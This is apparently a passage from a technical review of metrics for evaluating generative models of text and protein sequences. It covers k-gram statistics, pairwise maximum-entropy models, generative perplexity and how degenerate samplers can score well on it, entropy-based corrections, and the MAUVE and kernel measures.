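They then trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, on 100 MB of Wikipedia and generated 1 MB of text from it. Characters close together had about as much mutual information in the samples as in the real text, but characters far apart had much less. A Markov model that predicts each pair of characters from the previous pair had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the LSTM, but even at distances of about five characters, it had less than a fifth of the LSTM's mutual information.

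This is good evidence that the samples lacked long-range structure, though some of that structure was markup, which seems to supply much of the long-range information in the Wikipedia data. The limited amount of data is unlikely to explain the shortfall. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates of mutual information tend to be too high, especially at long distances. This error should be larger for the generated text, because there was less of it.

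Lin and Tegmark argue that a plot of mutual information against distance is much more informative about a model than its loss. The plot does show the distance at which a model fails, but it only measures dependence between two symbols at a time. In the exclusive-or source, every pair of bits has zero mutual information, so the plot is the same as for coin tosses.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. If a source picks one symbol at random and repeats it forever, any two symbols in the sequence have the maximum mutual information, however far apart they are, yet a program could continue the sequence by remembering just one symbol. They also construct two families of Gaussian distributions whose pairwise mutual information falls with distance in the same way. The mutual information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of the sequence's length in one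 family, but only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

They recommend measuring the information between whole blocks of text. Their direct estimate is the average log-probability that a language model gives to the second half of a passage when it has read the first half, minus the average when it has not. With Llama 3.1 405B as the language model, this estimate grew as a power law over thousands of tokens in books and Wikipedia. Both averages are log-likelihoods on real text, so they address the limits of pair counting by returning to likelihood.

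### From pairs to ten positions

In protein models, agreement can fade quickly as the order rises. McGee, Hauri and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of model in *The generative capacity of probabilistic protein sequence models*. A Potts model has a parameter for every pair of amino acids at every pair of positions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that generates sequences from hidden variables. An independent model has only the amino-acid frequencies for each position.

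To avoid running out of data, they fitted a Potts model to real proteins from the kinase family and trained all the models on a million sequences sampled from it. To score a trained model at order n, they chose n positions, not necessarily adjacent, and found the 20 most common combinations of amino acids there. They correlated the frequencies of these combinations in six million sequences from the Potts model with their frequencies in six million from the trained model, and averaged the result over 3,000 random choices of positions.

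The VAEs reproduced pairwise statistics well. Covariances between amino acids at two positions had a correlation with those of the source of 0.90 for a standard VAE and 0.92 for DeepSequence, a more elaborate VAE, compared with 0.99 for the refitted Potts model. At ten positions, the VAEs scored only about 0.4 and 0.5, while the Potts model stayed close to the highest score the sample size allowed.

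A source that is a Potts model favours the Potts model, but the Potts model still did better when McGee and colleagues repeated the test with a VAE as the source. The models ranked in the same order on natural kinases, but with only about 10,000 test sequences, the differences were smaller and the scores covered at most seven positions.

The Potts model did well at high orders because chains of pairwise interactions can produce many complex patterns, though McGee and colleagues name exclusive-or as an exception. When they added a single three-way interaction to a Potts source, their score detected that a pairwise model had failed to learn it, because the interaction affected frequencies at many other positions. An exclusive-or rule in an otherwise random sequence does not affect frequencies at other positions.

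*Phylogenetic corrections and higher-order sequence statistics in protein families* (Khatri, Levy and Haldane, 2025) used the same score to compare Potts models with MSA Transformer, a neural network trained on many protein families. When the source was a Potts model, MSA Transformer scored below even the independent model at low orders but slightly above it at high orders. An evaluation limited to pairs would therefore have ranked the independent model higher.

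### Why pairs seem sufficient in small systems

Some researchers have reported that pairwise models describe groups of about ten neurons almost perfectly. In these studies, time is divided into short bins, and each neuron is recorded as 1 if it fires in a bin and 0 if it doesn't. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, showed that success on such small groups says almost nothing about large ones. They measured the quality of a pairwise model by the ratio

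Δ = KL(P||pairwise model) / KL(P||independent model)

A ratio of 0 means that the pairwise model is perfect, and 1 that it is no better than treating the neurons as independent.

Suppose each neuron fires in 1% of bins. If the neurons were independent, 10,000 bins from 10 neurons would contain about 45 cases of two neurons firing together but only about one case of three. A pairwise model can therefore be completely wrong about triples without being wrong often. With 200 neurons, the average bin would contain about two such pairs and 1.3 such triples, so errors about triples would matter.

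Let N be the number of neurons and q the average probability that a neuron fires in a bin. While Nq is much smaller than 1, the KL of the independent model grows as (Nq)² and that of the pairwise model as (Nq)³, so Δ is proportional to Nq. Because this holds for any true distribution, a small Δ that rises linearly with N is guaranteed in advance and gives no information about large groups. Studying those requires N well above 1/q, which is 100 neurons in the example. Roudi and colleagues confirmed the formula on simulated groups with three-way interactions, and found that most published studies had been in or near the range where a small Δ is guaranteed.

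Shortening the bins lowers q and makes the pairwise model look even better. But it also makes neighbouring bins more dependent on each other, and these models do not include that dependence.

Roudi and colleagues don't extend this criticism to proteins, because most positions in a protein vary a lot. Even at conserved positions, the most common amino acid rarely has a frequency above 90%. 1/q would then be about ten positions, and most proteins are much longer. So the good results of Potts models on proteins are evidence in their favour.

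Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, later tested larger groups, using about two hours of recordings from the visual and auditory cortex of rats. The quantity 1 − Δ was close to 1 for very small groups and fell to about 0.2 at around 40 neurons, where it levelled off. The later part of this curve is less certain because the estimated entropy of the data also stopped growing at about 40 neurons, which may be the bias from too few observations that Paninski described. Olsen and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that it made little difference. The fall was already well under way at 20 neurons, where this bias is less of a concern.

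Olsen and colleagues also tested the pairwise model by how well it predicted correlations among three neurons. Even in groups of 30 and 50 neurons, where 1 − Δ was very low, its predictions looked good, but so did those of the independent model. Three-way frequencies depend mostly on how often each neuron fires, so almost any model with the right firing rates will come close. When they subtracted the average rates, both models predicted the remaining correlations very badly. Raw k-gram frequencies have the same weakness, since a trigram of common letters tends to be common even if the letters are independent.

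A model can also match every average and pair correlation and still produce unrealistic samples. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that pairwise models of large groups of neurons, fitted to values typical of the cortex, predict a second kind of activity that does not appear in the recordings, in which up to 90% of the neurons fire together for long periods.

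### A k-gram model can win

Anyone can build a model that matches k-gram statistics extremely well by counting the k-grams in the training data and sampling from the resulting table. As the training data grow, the k-gram frequencies of its samples approach those of the source, so its k-gram KL goes to zero. A much better model with one small bias will have a higher k-gram KL than this one.

Take the three-bit source again. Coin tossing is exactly what a bigram model would learn from it. Now suppose that another model has learned the exclusive-or rule but makes the first bit of each block a 1 in 55% of cases:

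| Model | Bigram KL, bits | Extra held-out loss per block, bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin tosses | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the rule, slightly biased | 0.0025 | 0.0073 |

The biased model is about 140 times closer to the source by held-out loss, but it ranks second by bigram statistics. More data would only make that ranking more certain.

This happens with real text too. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) fitted a 5-gram model to news sentences and scored its samples with BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. The samples scored 20.67 and the training data scored 20.73, but the samples were very poor. They were also not repetitive, since their self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's own samples, was slightly lower than that of real sentences.

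BLEU isn't a divergence, and a generator that repeats one sentence from the corpus gets a perfect score, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), researchers adjusted a neural model's temperature until its BLEU equalled that of the training data, but its sentences still had little content. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, damaged real text by controlled amounts and found that neither BLEU nor self-BLEU detected the loss of meaning.

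A larger comparison appeared in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), where Meister and Cotterell trained several models on Wikipedia and compared a million samples from each with a million test texts. For word frequencies, they reported the largest gap for any single word. For text length and for the shares of stopwords (such as "that" and "so") and of symbols in each text, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These are the results for three of the models with unmodified sampling, where lower is better:

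| Model | Perplexity | Word frequencies | Length | Stopwords | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 23.5 | 0.0069 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.081 |
| LSTM | 49.3 | 0.0034 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| Trigram | not reported | 0.0029 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.044 |

The trigram model came first on word frequencies. The LSTM did better than the Transformer on all four statistics, even though the Transformer's loss was about 1.07 bits per token lower, which is a large difference. Sampling noise can't explain this, because there were a million texts on each side. The statistics measure something other than how well a model predicts text.

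Agreement with a general law of language is even weaker evidence than agreement with the test data. The samples in the study that best fitted Zipf's law came from the trigram model with beam sampling, which keeps only the most probable of several candidate continuations. They fitted the law better than the real text did, but were the worst to read. An earlier study of newspaper sentences, *An Analysis of the Ability of Statistical Language Models* (Ghodsi and DeNero, 2016), fitted Zipf's law to samples from several models. The model whose exponent was closest to that of real text (0.993 against 0.992) drew every word independently. Even random strings of letters and spaces have Zipf-like word frequencies (Li, 1992, cited in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, 2025). *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024) considers eight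 such laws, but adding more laws doesn't help much if a very poor generator can satisfy them.

A sampler that prints random documents from its training set is even harder to beat. If the training and test sets come from the same source, its output differs from the test set only by sampling noise, for subsequences of every length. Khatri and colleagues use this comparison, training set against reference set, as the highest score that a perfect model could expect, so a copy of the training set would reach it. But such a copy is useless as a model of the source, and its held-out loss is infinite.

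A k-gram model and the training set are both worth including as baselines. If either scores better than every serious model on some statistic, we can't use that statistic to decide which serious model is best.

### Pooling hides differences between sequences

A k-gram table pools counts from all the samples, so it doesn't record which k-grams occurred together in one document. Suppose every real document has 20 paragraphs, and half the documents are entirely in English and half entirely in French. A model writes perfect paragraphs but chooses the language of each one by tossing a coin. If no k-gram crosses a paragraph break, the model's pooled frequencies are identical to those of the real documents for every k up to the length of a paragraph. But only about one in 524,000 of the model's documents is in a single language.

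The model gives each real document a probability 2¹⁹ times too low, so its extra held-out loss is 19 bits per document. A paired comparison with a model that keeps to one language would easily detect this loss.

One can also detect it from samples by calculating a statistic for each document and comparing its distribution across real and generated documents. The share of English paragraphs is always 0 or 1 in the real documents and usually near one half in the generated ones. The trigram results above look like a naturally occurring case. That model had the best word frequencies overall but the worst distribution of stopwords across texts, perhaps because a model that conditions on only two words can't keep to a terse or wordy style.

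McGee and colleagues found the same kind of failure in proteins by counting the positions at which two sequences from the same set differ. The independent model matched the source's amino-acid frequencies at every position and its most common number of differences, about 179, but produced too few pairs of very similar or very different sequences. The total variation distance between its distribution of differences and the source's was about 0.24, compared with 0.007 for the Potts model.

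The ranking can also depend on which real sequences go into the pool. Protein databases contain large clusters of close relatives, which raise the frequencies of whatever combinations the relatives share. Earlier work had found that MSA Transformer matched higher-order statistics better than a Potts model. Khatri and colleagues reproduced this result and traced it to the Potts software, which removed close relatives before training, while the reference set still contained them. When they trained and tested the Potts model on unfiltered data, it matched the statistics better than MSA Transformer. It generally also did better when they removed relatives from both sets, which reduced one family from about 73,000 sequences to 12,900. The filtered and unfiltered sets represent different sources P, so the evaluator has to decide which one the model should match.

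### Finding gross faults

Short-order statistics are useful for detecting and locating large faults in the sampler. When Meister and Cotterell switched the Transformer from ordinary sampling to beam sampling, the distance for text length rose from 0.031 to 0.481 and the distance for stopwords rose from 0.023 to 0.323. The trained model was the same, so its held-out likelihood couldn't have revealed the problem. A fault of this size can be detected with only 100 texts on each side, since chance alone then produces a distance above 0.19 only about 5% of the time. It would take nearly 4,000 texts on each side to be confident that a distance of 0.031 wasn't noise.

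One can find the cause by sorting the k-grams by how much each adds to the divergence. For example, if a bug in the decoding software sometimes inserts an extra space, double spaces might make up 2% of the sampled bigrams but only 0.01% of the real ones. Their term in the reverse KL would be 0.02 log₂ 200 ≈ 0.15 bits, probably the largest in the list, so anyone who reads the top few entries would see the problem.

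Grouping the counts by position can narrow the search further. In the newspaper sentences that Ghodsi and DeNero studied, about 15% of first words were pronouns, and after the first word pronouns became slowly rarer towards the end of the sentence. The n-gram models matched the pronoun frequency in the first few words, but after that it stayed constant in their samples. They also produced the wrong distribution of sentence lengths, and going from trigrams to 5-grams didn't help. In the protein comparison, amino-acid frequencies at single positions were enough to show that MSA Transformer's sequences varied too little.

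## Scoring a model's samples with a second model

Short subsequences capture little of a text's long-range structure, but a good language model has learned much of it. Many evaluators therefore score samples with a second, fixed model R. They draw texts from the evaluated model M's sampler and compute R's perplexity on them. This is called generative perplexity, and papers treat lower values as better. It differs from M's own perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities M gives to real text.

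Scoring samples with a second model is the usual way to compare diffusion language models, since nobody can compute their likelihoods exactly. The scoring model R is most often GPT-2 Large, and the diffusion models are usually trained on OpenWebText, a public approximation of GPT-2's training data.

### Why a collapsed sampler gets the best score

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, derive the measure from held-out log-loss by exchanging the roles of model and data. Instead of averaging −log M(x) over real texts, one would average −log P(x) over the model's samples. P is unknown, so R takes its place:

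log-score = −Σ G(x) log R(x)

Generative perplexity is the exponential of this log-score per token. The log-score is the cross-entropy of R on data from G, so it splits into an entropy and a divergence, as every cross-entropy does:

log-score = H(G) + KL(G||R)

Unlike the entropy term H(P) in held-out log-loss, H(G) doesn't cancel when we compare models, because it differs between samplers. A sampler can lower its score by producing text that is more plausible under R, or just by producing less varied text. The divergence term, a reverse KL, penalizes this loss of variety only slightly, because it stays small when a sampler omits part of the data.

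Let x* be the sequence to which R gives the highest probability. No sample has a log-loss below −log R(x*), so no average can be lower either, and a sampler that outputs x* every time reaches this minimum. A sampler that reproduces R exactly has a log-score of H(R), which is higher unless all the sequences R can produce are equally probable. Nothing in between discourages collapse. If a sampler draws from R but outputs x* instead in a share α of cases, its log-score is

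(1 − α) H(R) − α log R(x*)

so every increase in α improves the score.

### A perfect model at five temperatures

Consider a source that emits one of four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and suppose that M and R both match it perfectly. R's log-losses on the four symbols are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so real data have a log-score of 1.75 bits. Sampling from M at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22. The log-score falls to

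(16 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3)/22 = 1.36 bits

which is better than the score of real data. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Log-score, bits | Entropy of G, bits | Forward KL, bits | Reverse KL, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
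| near 0 | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |

As the temperature drops below 1, the score improves even though the samples move further from the source. Temperature 2 gets the worst score, though its samples are closer to the source than those at 0.5 in both directions of the divergence. M has the best possible held-out likelihood in every row. Tuning the temperature for the lowest (best) score would produce a sampler that always emits the first symbol.

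### Reporting an entropy as well

To catch collapse, most papers also report unigram entropy, the average entropy within a sample. One counts how often each token occurs in a sample, computes the entropy of those frequencies, and averages over the samples. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of zero, while a text of 1,024 different tokens has the maximum for that length, ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats. Real OpenWebText passages of 1,024 tokens average about 5.4 to 5.5. Franca and Tong's 128-token passages from LM1B, a collection of shuffled news sentences, average only 4.33. Much of that difference is due to length, so entropies are comparable only between texts of equal length.

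Even with both numbers, published results for the same models can conflict. Jiang and colleagues and Franca and Tong both scored three diffusion models with GPT-2 Large after 1,024 sampling steps, along with an autoregressive baseline:

| Model | Score, Jiang and colleagues | Entropy | Score, Franca and Tong | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive | 35.36 | 5.58 | 35.3 | 5.58 |
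| MDLM | 42.25 | 5.28 | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| SEDD | 41.03 | 5.26 | 110.0 | 5.62 |
| Duo | 77.18 | 5.54 | 90.8 | 5.43 |

Duo is the worst of the three diffusion models in one study and the best in the other. The scoring seems consistent, since the autoregressive results are almost identical in both. The disagreement must come mostly from samples generated with different checkpoints or sampler settings. Numerical precision in the sampler is one possible cause, because low precision reduces both numbers in this way.

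### Comparing curves

Pynadath and colleagues explain why small changes in entropy have a large effect on generative perplexity. If KL(G||R) stays fixed while the entropy of G falls by δ nats per token, the perplexity is multiplied by e^−δ. A fall of 0.3 nats therefore lowers it by 26% without bringing the samples closer to R.

They compared MDLM, Duo and a third diffusion model, CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures between 0.875 and 1, and each combination gave a different ranking. They describe the entropies as reasonable and within about 0.3 nats of each other. This holds for most of the comparisons, but with eight sampling steps, one combination gave Duo an entropy of 5.07 and MDLM 5.89, a gap of 0.82 nats. Other reversals in the ranking occurred with much smaller entropy gaps.

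Their proposal is to sample each model at many temperatures and plot generative perplexity against entropy, which gives a curve for each model. They call these curves generative frontiers. NVIDIA also recommends a curve of this kind in a blog post on masked diffusion models. Rearranging the decomposition shows how to read the plot:

KL(G||R) = log-score − H(G)

One sampler is closer to R than another if it has higher entropy at the same score, or a lower score at the same entropy. A model whose curve lies below another's at every entropy is closer to R throughout. Comparing a single point from each model usually doesn't show which is closer, because one tends to have the lower score and the other the higher entropy.

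When curves cross, the ranking depends on where the models are compared. Pynadath and colleagues suggest comparing them at the entropy of real text. In the OpenWebText validation set, this averages 5.43 nats, with the middle half of passages between 5.37 and 5.55. Duo had the best score at this entropy. When the researchers instead matched the models at a perplexity of about 17, roughly that of real text, CANDI had the highest entropy.

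The reference value is open to dispute. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026) cite a range of 5.60 to 5.70 for natural OpenWebText, which doesn't overlap with the interval above. They plotted a curve for each model by varying the number of sampling steps from 32 to 1,024, with 256 samples per point. One of their own models reached a lower score in 64 steps than a standard masked diffusion model did in up to 1,024, at about the same entropy. This comparison is more informative than one between the two models' best scores, provided the entropies measure what they should.

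The curves may also fail to show real progress. Pynadath and colleagues found that curves for models trained for 50,000 steps nearly coincided with those for models trained for 1,000,000 steps, and they conclude that short runs are enough for trying out new methods. But longer training usually improves a model's performance on other tasks, and they acknowledge that generative perplexity may not reflect the later gains.

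### The assumptions behind the curves

Reading the curves this way requires three assumptions, which Pynadath and colleagues state explicitly:

1. R is a good approximation to the data distribution P.
2. Generative perplexity ranks samplers in the order of their cross-entropies under R.
3. Within-sample entropy ranks samplers in the order of H(G), the entropy over whole sequences.

GPT-2 Large is a reasonable stand-in for OpenWebText, and generative perplexity directly estimates the cross-entropy, so the assumption about entropy is the weak point. Within-sample entropy can't simply replace H(G) in the formula. Real text in Franca and Tong's benchmark has a generative perplexity of 17.1, or a log-score of 2.84 nats per token, and a within-sample entropy of 5.48. Subtracting the entropy from the log-score gives a KL divergence of −2.64 nats per token, which is impossible because KL divergence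 can't be negative. Within-sample entropy is too large because it ignores word order, and a word is much easier to predict from the words before it than from its frequency alone.

The curves only need within-sample entropy to rank samplers correctly, though, and Pynadath and colleagues argue that it does. They treat it as an approximation to the average entropy of the token at each position. The sum of the entropies at all positions is an upper limit on H(G), so a lower within-sample entropy would mean a lower limit. But the sampler with the higher limit can still have the lower entropy, so the limits don't establish the ranking. The approximation also fails for a sampler that produces the same varied text every time, because the entropy within that text is high while the entropy at every position is zero.

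### Four samplers that need no training

Franca and Tong tested whether such failures matter by building four samplers from token and phrase counts alone, without training anything or consulting R:

- The independent sampler draws every token separately from the k most frequent tokens in the corpus, in proportion to their frequencies.
- Mirror draws the first half of a text in the same way and copies it to make the second half.
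- Periodic lists the k most frequent tokens in order of frequency and cycles through the list until the text is long enough, so every sample is identical.
- Phrase bank strings together five-token phrases, which it draws at random from the m most frequent phrases in the corpus.

For OpenWebText, k was 64 for the independent sampler, 5,000 for Mirror and 400 for Periodic, and m was 5,000. For LM1B, the corresponding values were 32, 5,000, 64 and 1,000. Franca and Tong scored 1,024 samples from each with GPT-2 Large:

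| Source of texts | OpenWebText score | Entropy | LM1B score | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 56.9 | 4.33 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 29.4 | 4.16 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 62.0 | 3.84 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 79.4 | 4.04 |
| Independent | 99.9 | 3.78 | 75.0 | 2.99 |
| Best-scoring diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 72.1 | 4.19 |

On LM1B, the score of the fixed cycle, which begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop, is about half that of real text. On OpenWebText, the cycle has a better score and a higher entropy than 11 of the 12 trained models, so the rule for reading the curves places it closer to R than those models. But its true entropy is zero, so its whole log-score of 2.98 nats per token is divergence from R. The autoregressive baseline has a log-score of 3.56, so it is closer to R if its true entropy exceeds 0.59 nats per token, as it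 surely does for varied English text.

The cycle probably scores well because GPT-2 is good at continuing a repeated pattern. A text of 1,024 tokens goes through the list about two and a half times. If GPT-2 predicted every token after the first pass perfectly, the first 400 tokens could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still score 19.6. Shorter cycles score even better. Cycles of roughly 180 to 280 tokens, whose entropy falls in the range of the trained models, scored between 4.73 and 7.14.

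These texts are obviously not the output of a good model, but a trained model in the same benchmark had a milder form of the problem. CoBit-M had the best score of any trained model on OpenWebText, and its entropy of 5.39 is within the range that Pynadath and colleagues recommend. But its self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between different samples, was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text. As Franca and Tong increased the number of sampling steps, CoBit-M's score improved while its samples became more alike. Another model, ELF-B, also improved its score with more steps, but it did so by repeating tokens within each text, which did lower its within-sample entropy.

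A better judge would fix only some of these problems. Three of four language models that compared texts in pairs ranked all four untrained samplers below every trained model, so they recognised incoherent text. But Nemotron, the judge that agreed best with human raters, rated CoBit-M slightly above the autoregressive baseline, even though CoBit-M's samples were similar to one another. Any score s(x) that rates one text at a time, including a human rating, can't account for similarity between samples. A sampler that always repeats the top-rated text gets the highest possible average score, because the average of s(x) can't exceed its maximum.

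### Degraded collections of real text

Jiang and colleagues approached the same weakness from the other side, by damaging real text. Each of their collections has 512 OpenWebText texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Within-sample entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| A different passage in each text, repeated | 4.63 | 5.264 |
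| Unrelated passages stitched together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| Mixture of repeated and stitched texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The copied passage was the candidate with the lowest generative perplexity among those with above-average entropy. The resulting collection scores better than real text on both measures, even though it contains only one text. The stitched texts join fragments of about 256 tokens from passages that GPT-2 predicted easily, and one jumps from Android development to American football.

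The mixture shows how two faults can cancel in the average entropy. Its 205 repetitive texts average 5.118, and its 307 stitched texts average 5.650. The overall average is almost exactly that of real text, and the score is 25% better. Plotting each text's entropy instead of reporting the mean would have revealed two separate groups.

A low score at least gives a reason to look more closely, but a collection can lose seven eighths of its distinct texts with little change in score or entropy. In a separate experiment with 128-token texts, Jiang and colleagues reduced a collection of 512 different texts to 64 texts repeated eight times each. The score fell from 25.96 to 25.69 and the entropy from 4.275 to 4.273.

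They also prove that this can happen with far fewer texts. Suppose all texts have the same length, and plot each as a point whose coordinates are its log-loss under R and its entropy. The two reported numbers depend only on the average position of the points. That average always lies in a triangle formed by three of the points, on a line segment between two, or at a single point, so a suitable weighting of at most three texts gives the same average. A sampler that produces only three texts can therefore match both numbers for a collection of any size. More samples would measure the two averages more precisely but would not distinguish the two samplers.

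### Entropy across samples

Within-sample entropy misses this kind of collapse because it treats each text separately, so the average doesn't show whether one text is a copy of another. Detecting repetition across texts requires a statistic that combines them.

One option, which uses the same token counts, is to compute the entropy of the token frequencies pooled across all samples and subtract the average within-sample entropy. For texts of equal length, the difference is zero when every text has the same token frequencies, as copies do. In collections of 1,024 texts, Jiang and colleagues measured a difference of 2.08 nats for real text and 0.21 for versions of a single article with different names and numbers. No two of those versions were identical, so a search for exact duplicates would have found nothing. But the mixture of repeated and stitched texts scored 2.09, about the same as real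 text. A small stock of repeated texts can also go undetected, because with m equally common texts the difference can be as large as ln m, so ten texts with very different vocabularies could reach the value for real text.

Franca and Tong recommend position-wise entropy, which is the entropy of the tokens at the same position in every sample (the 50th, say), averaged over all positions. It is zero when all the samples are identical. The versions of one article in Jiang and colleagues' 512-text collection agree at 986 of 1,024 positions, so their position-wise entropy can't exceed (38/1,024) × ln 512 = 0.23 nats.

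For samples of length L, the exact relation to the entropy of whole sequences is

H(G) = L × (position-wise entropy) − T

where T, the total correlation, measures all the dependence between positions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the positions are independent. Franca and Tong suggest that anyone who still has to report generative perplexity should divide it by the exponential of the position-wise entropy. By the formula above, this gives

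adjusted score = exp( (KL(G||R) − T) / L )

The adjustment removes the advantage of printing the same text every time, but any dependence between positions now improves the score, whether it comes from grammar or from mindless copying. Mirror has the same position-wise entropy as an independent sampler with the same k, but Mirror's total entropy is half as large because the first half of each text determines the second. Its adjusted score is better than that of any trained diffusion model in the benchmark.

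Position-wise entropy would also fail if each sample started at a random point in the 400-token cycle. Every position would then be equally likely to hold any of the 400 tokens, so the position-wise entropy would be ln 400 = 5.99 nats, and the entropy within each sample would still be about 5.9. But only 400 outputs would be possible, so the true entropy would be 5.99 nats for the whole text, or 0.006 per token. The pooled difference would reveal the problem because it would be close to zero.

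Position-wise entropy also has the undersampling bias that Paninski described. With 1,024 samples, the estimate at any position can't exceed 6.93 nats. The pooled entropy of real text in Jiang and colleagues' data was 7.51 nats, and the true value at most positions in a long text is probably close to that. The estimate therefore tends to be too low for varied samplers, and comparisons need equal sample sizes.

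Estimating H(G) directly from the samples also fails, because almost all of 1,024 long texts will be different. The estimate will be about ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats for the whole sequence, whether the sampler can produce a few thousand texts or many billions.

### When the score is useful

For an autoregressive model, the entropy problem is avoidable because the sampler's own probabilities are available. The average of −log G(x) over its samples is an unbiased estimate of H(G), and subtracting it from the log-score estimates KL(G||R). The probabilities must include the effects of temperature and truncation. This measure no longer favours low entropy in itself but, like any reverse KL, barely penalises a model for omitting sequences that are likely under R.

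When those probabilities are unavailable, generative perplexity is most useful as a check for incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues cut each of their 128-token texts into four blocks and reordered the blocks. The score rose from 25.96 to 49.65, while the within-sample entropy hardly changed. Short k-gram counts would barely change either, since only the k-grams that span the three joins between blocks are new. Faults in a small share of texts are harder to see in the average. Replacing part of every text with 13 foreign tokens raised the score to 44.25, but when only a tenth of the texts had this fault, the score was 27.41.

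Samples should score close to real text of the same length under the same judge model, not as low as possible. A much higher score suggests incoherent or overly random samples, while a much lower one suggests repetition or a loss of variety. Formatting can also affect the score. Doubling the spaces in real text lowered its score from 25.96 to 14.31. Sorting the samples by score and reading those at both ends is a quick way to find the cause.

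The curves of Pynadath and colleagues compare models better than single scores do, as long as a separate check rules out repetition across samples. The fixed cycle and Mirror are useful baselines for any combination of scores, just as a k-gram model is for k-gram statistics.

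## Comparing whole collections of samples and test sequences

A score that rates one text at a time can't show that a sampler repeats itself. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the whole set of samples with a set of real texts. One way is to compare k-gram counts, but these capture little of each text. Most alternatives convert every text into a simpler representation, such as a list of numbers from a neural network, and compare the two sets of representations.

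### What a representation can hide

As with k-grams at a fixed position, the KL between whole texts is the KL between their representations plus a non-negative term for differences among texts with the same representation. Using a fixed representation therefore never increases the KL, and the same holds for reverse KL and every other f-divergence. For example, a representation might only assign each text to one of 100 topics. The divergence between representations is then zero for a sampler that has memorised one text per topic and outputs each as often as its topic occurs in the test data.

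Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, conclude that we may be able to use a set of features to show that a model is poor, but can't use it to show that a model is good. Even a measured difference needs careful interpretation, because this rule concerns exact distributions and finite samples add noise. Every measure below therefore needs a baseline computed by comparing one set of real sequences with another.

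### MAUVE

MAUVE compares the two sets after sorting the texts into clusters. The usual version works like this:

1. Run every text through a language model, usually GPT-2 Large, and keep the network's internal state at the last token.
2. Pool the real and generated texts and group these states into clusters, about one for every ten texts in each set.
3. Compute the share of each set in each cluster. This gives two tables, P and G.
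4. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)G and compute KL(P||R) and KL(G||R).
5. Multiply both divergences by a constant, usually 5, and plot exp(−KL) for one against exp(−KL) for the other. The score is the area under the curve, from near 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical tables.

As in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, comparing each table with a mixture keeps the divergences finite.

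Suppose the real texts are split equally between two clusters and all the samples are in the first. At λ = 1/2, the mixture R has weight 0.75 on the first cluster and 0.25 on the second, so KL(P||R) is 0.14 nats and KL(G||R) is 0.29 nats. The MAUVE score, which is the area under the curve, is 0.28. If we swap the two sets, so that half the samples are in a cluster with no real texts, the score is again 0.28. MAUVE penalises both missing and spurious text, but one has to look at the clusters to tell which of the two lowered the score.

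Jiang and colleagues tested MAUVE on their altered collections of 512 real texts of 128 tokens. Unaltered text scored 0.960, while 64 texts repeated eight times each scored 0.057 and one text repeated 512 times scored 0.004. The clustering probably helps MAUVE detect repetition, because the clusters are fitted to both sets and repeated texts can form their own. But cutting every text into four blocks and reordering them only lowered the score to 0.954, and replacing 13 tokens in every text lowered it to 0.958, both within the variation between runs. Doubling the spaces, a formatting change, lowered it to 0.073, almost as low as repeating 64 texts.

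The score also depends on sample size. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, because the smaller sample is grouped into fewer clusters, which hide more differences. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.62 with 1,024 texts but only 0.36 with 128. The ranking changed too, with Duo fourth at 128 texts and eighth at 1,024. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the sample sizes match.

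### Kernel measures

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two texts are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent real texts, Y and Y′ are independent samples, and E is the average. If the real texts and the samples come from the same distribution, the result is zero. A sampler that always produces the same text makes the second term as large as possible.

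The kernel k determines which differences MMD² can detect. If k multiplies two feature lists entry by entry and sums the results, MMD² is the squared distance between the average list for the samples and the average list for the test sequences, so it does not detect differences that leave these averages unchanged. A Gaussian kernel, which falls as the squared distance between two lists grows, can in principle detect any difference in how the features are distributed.

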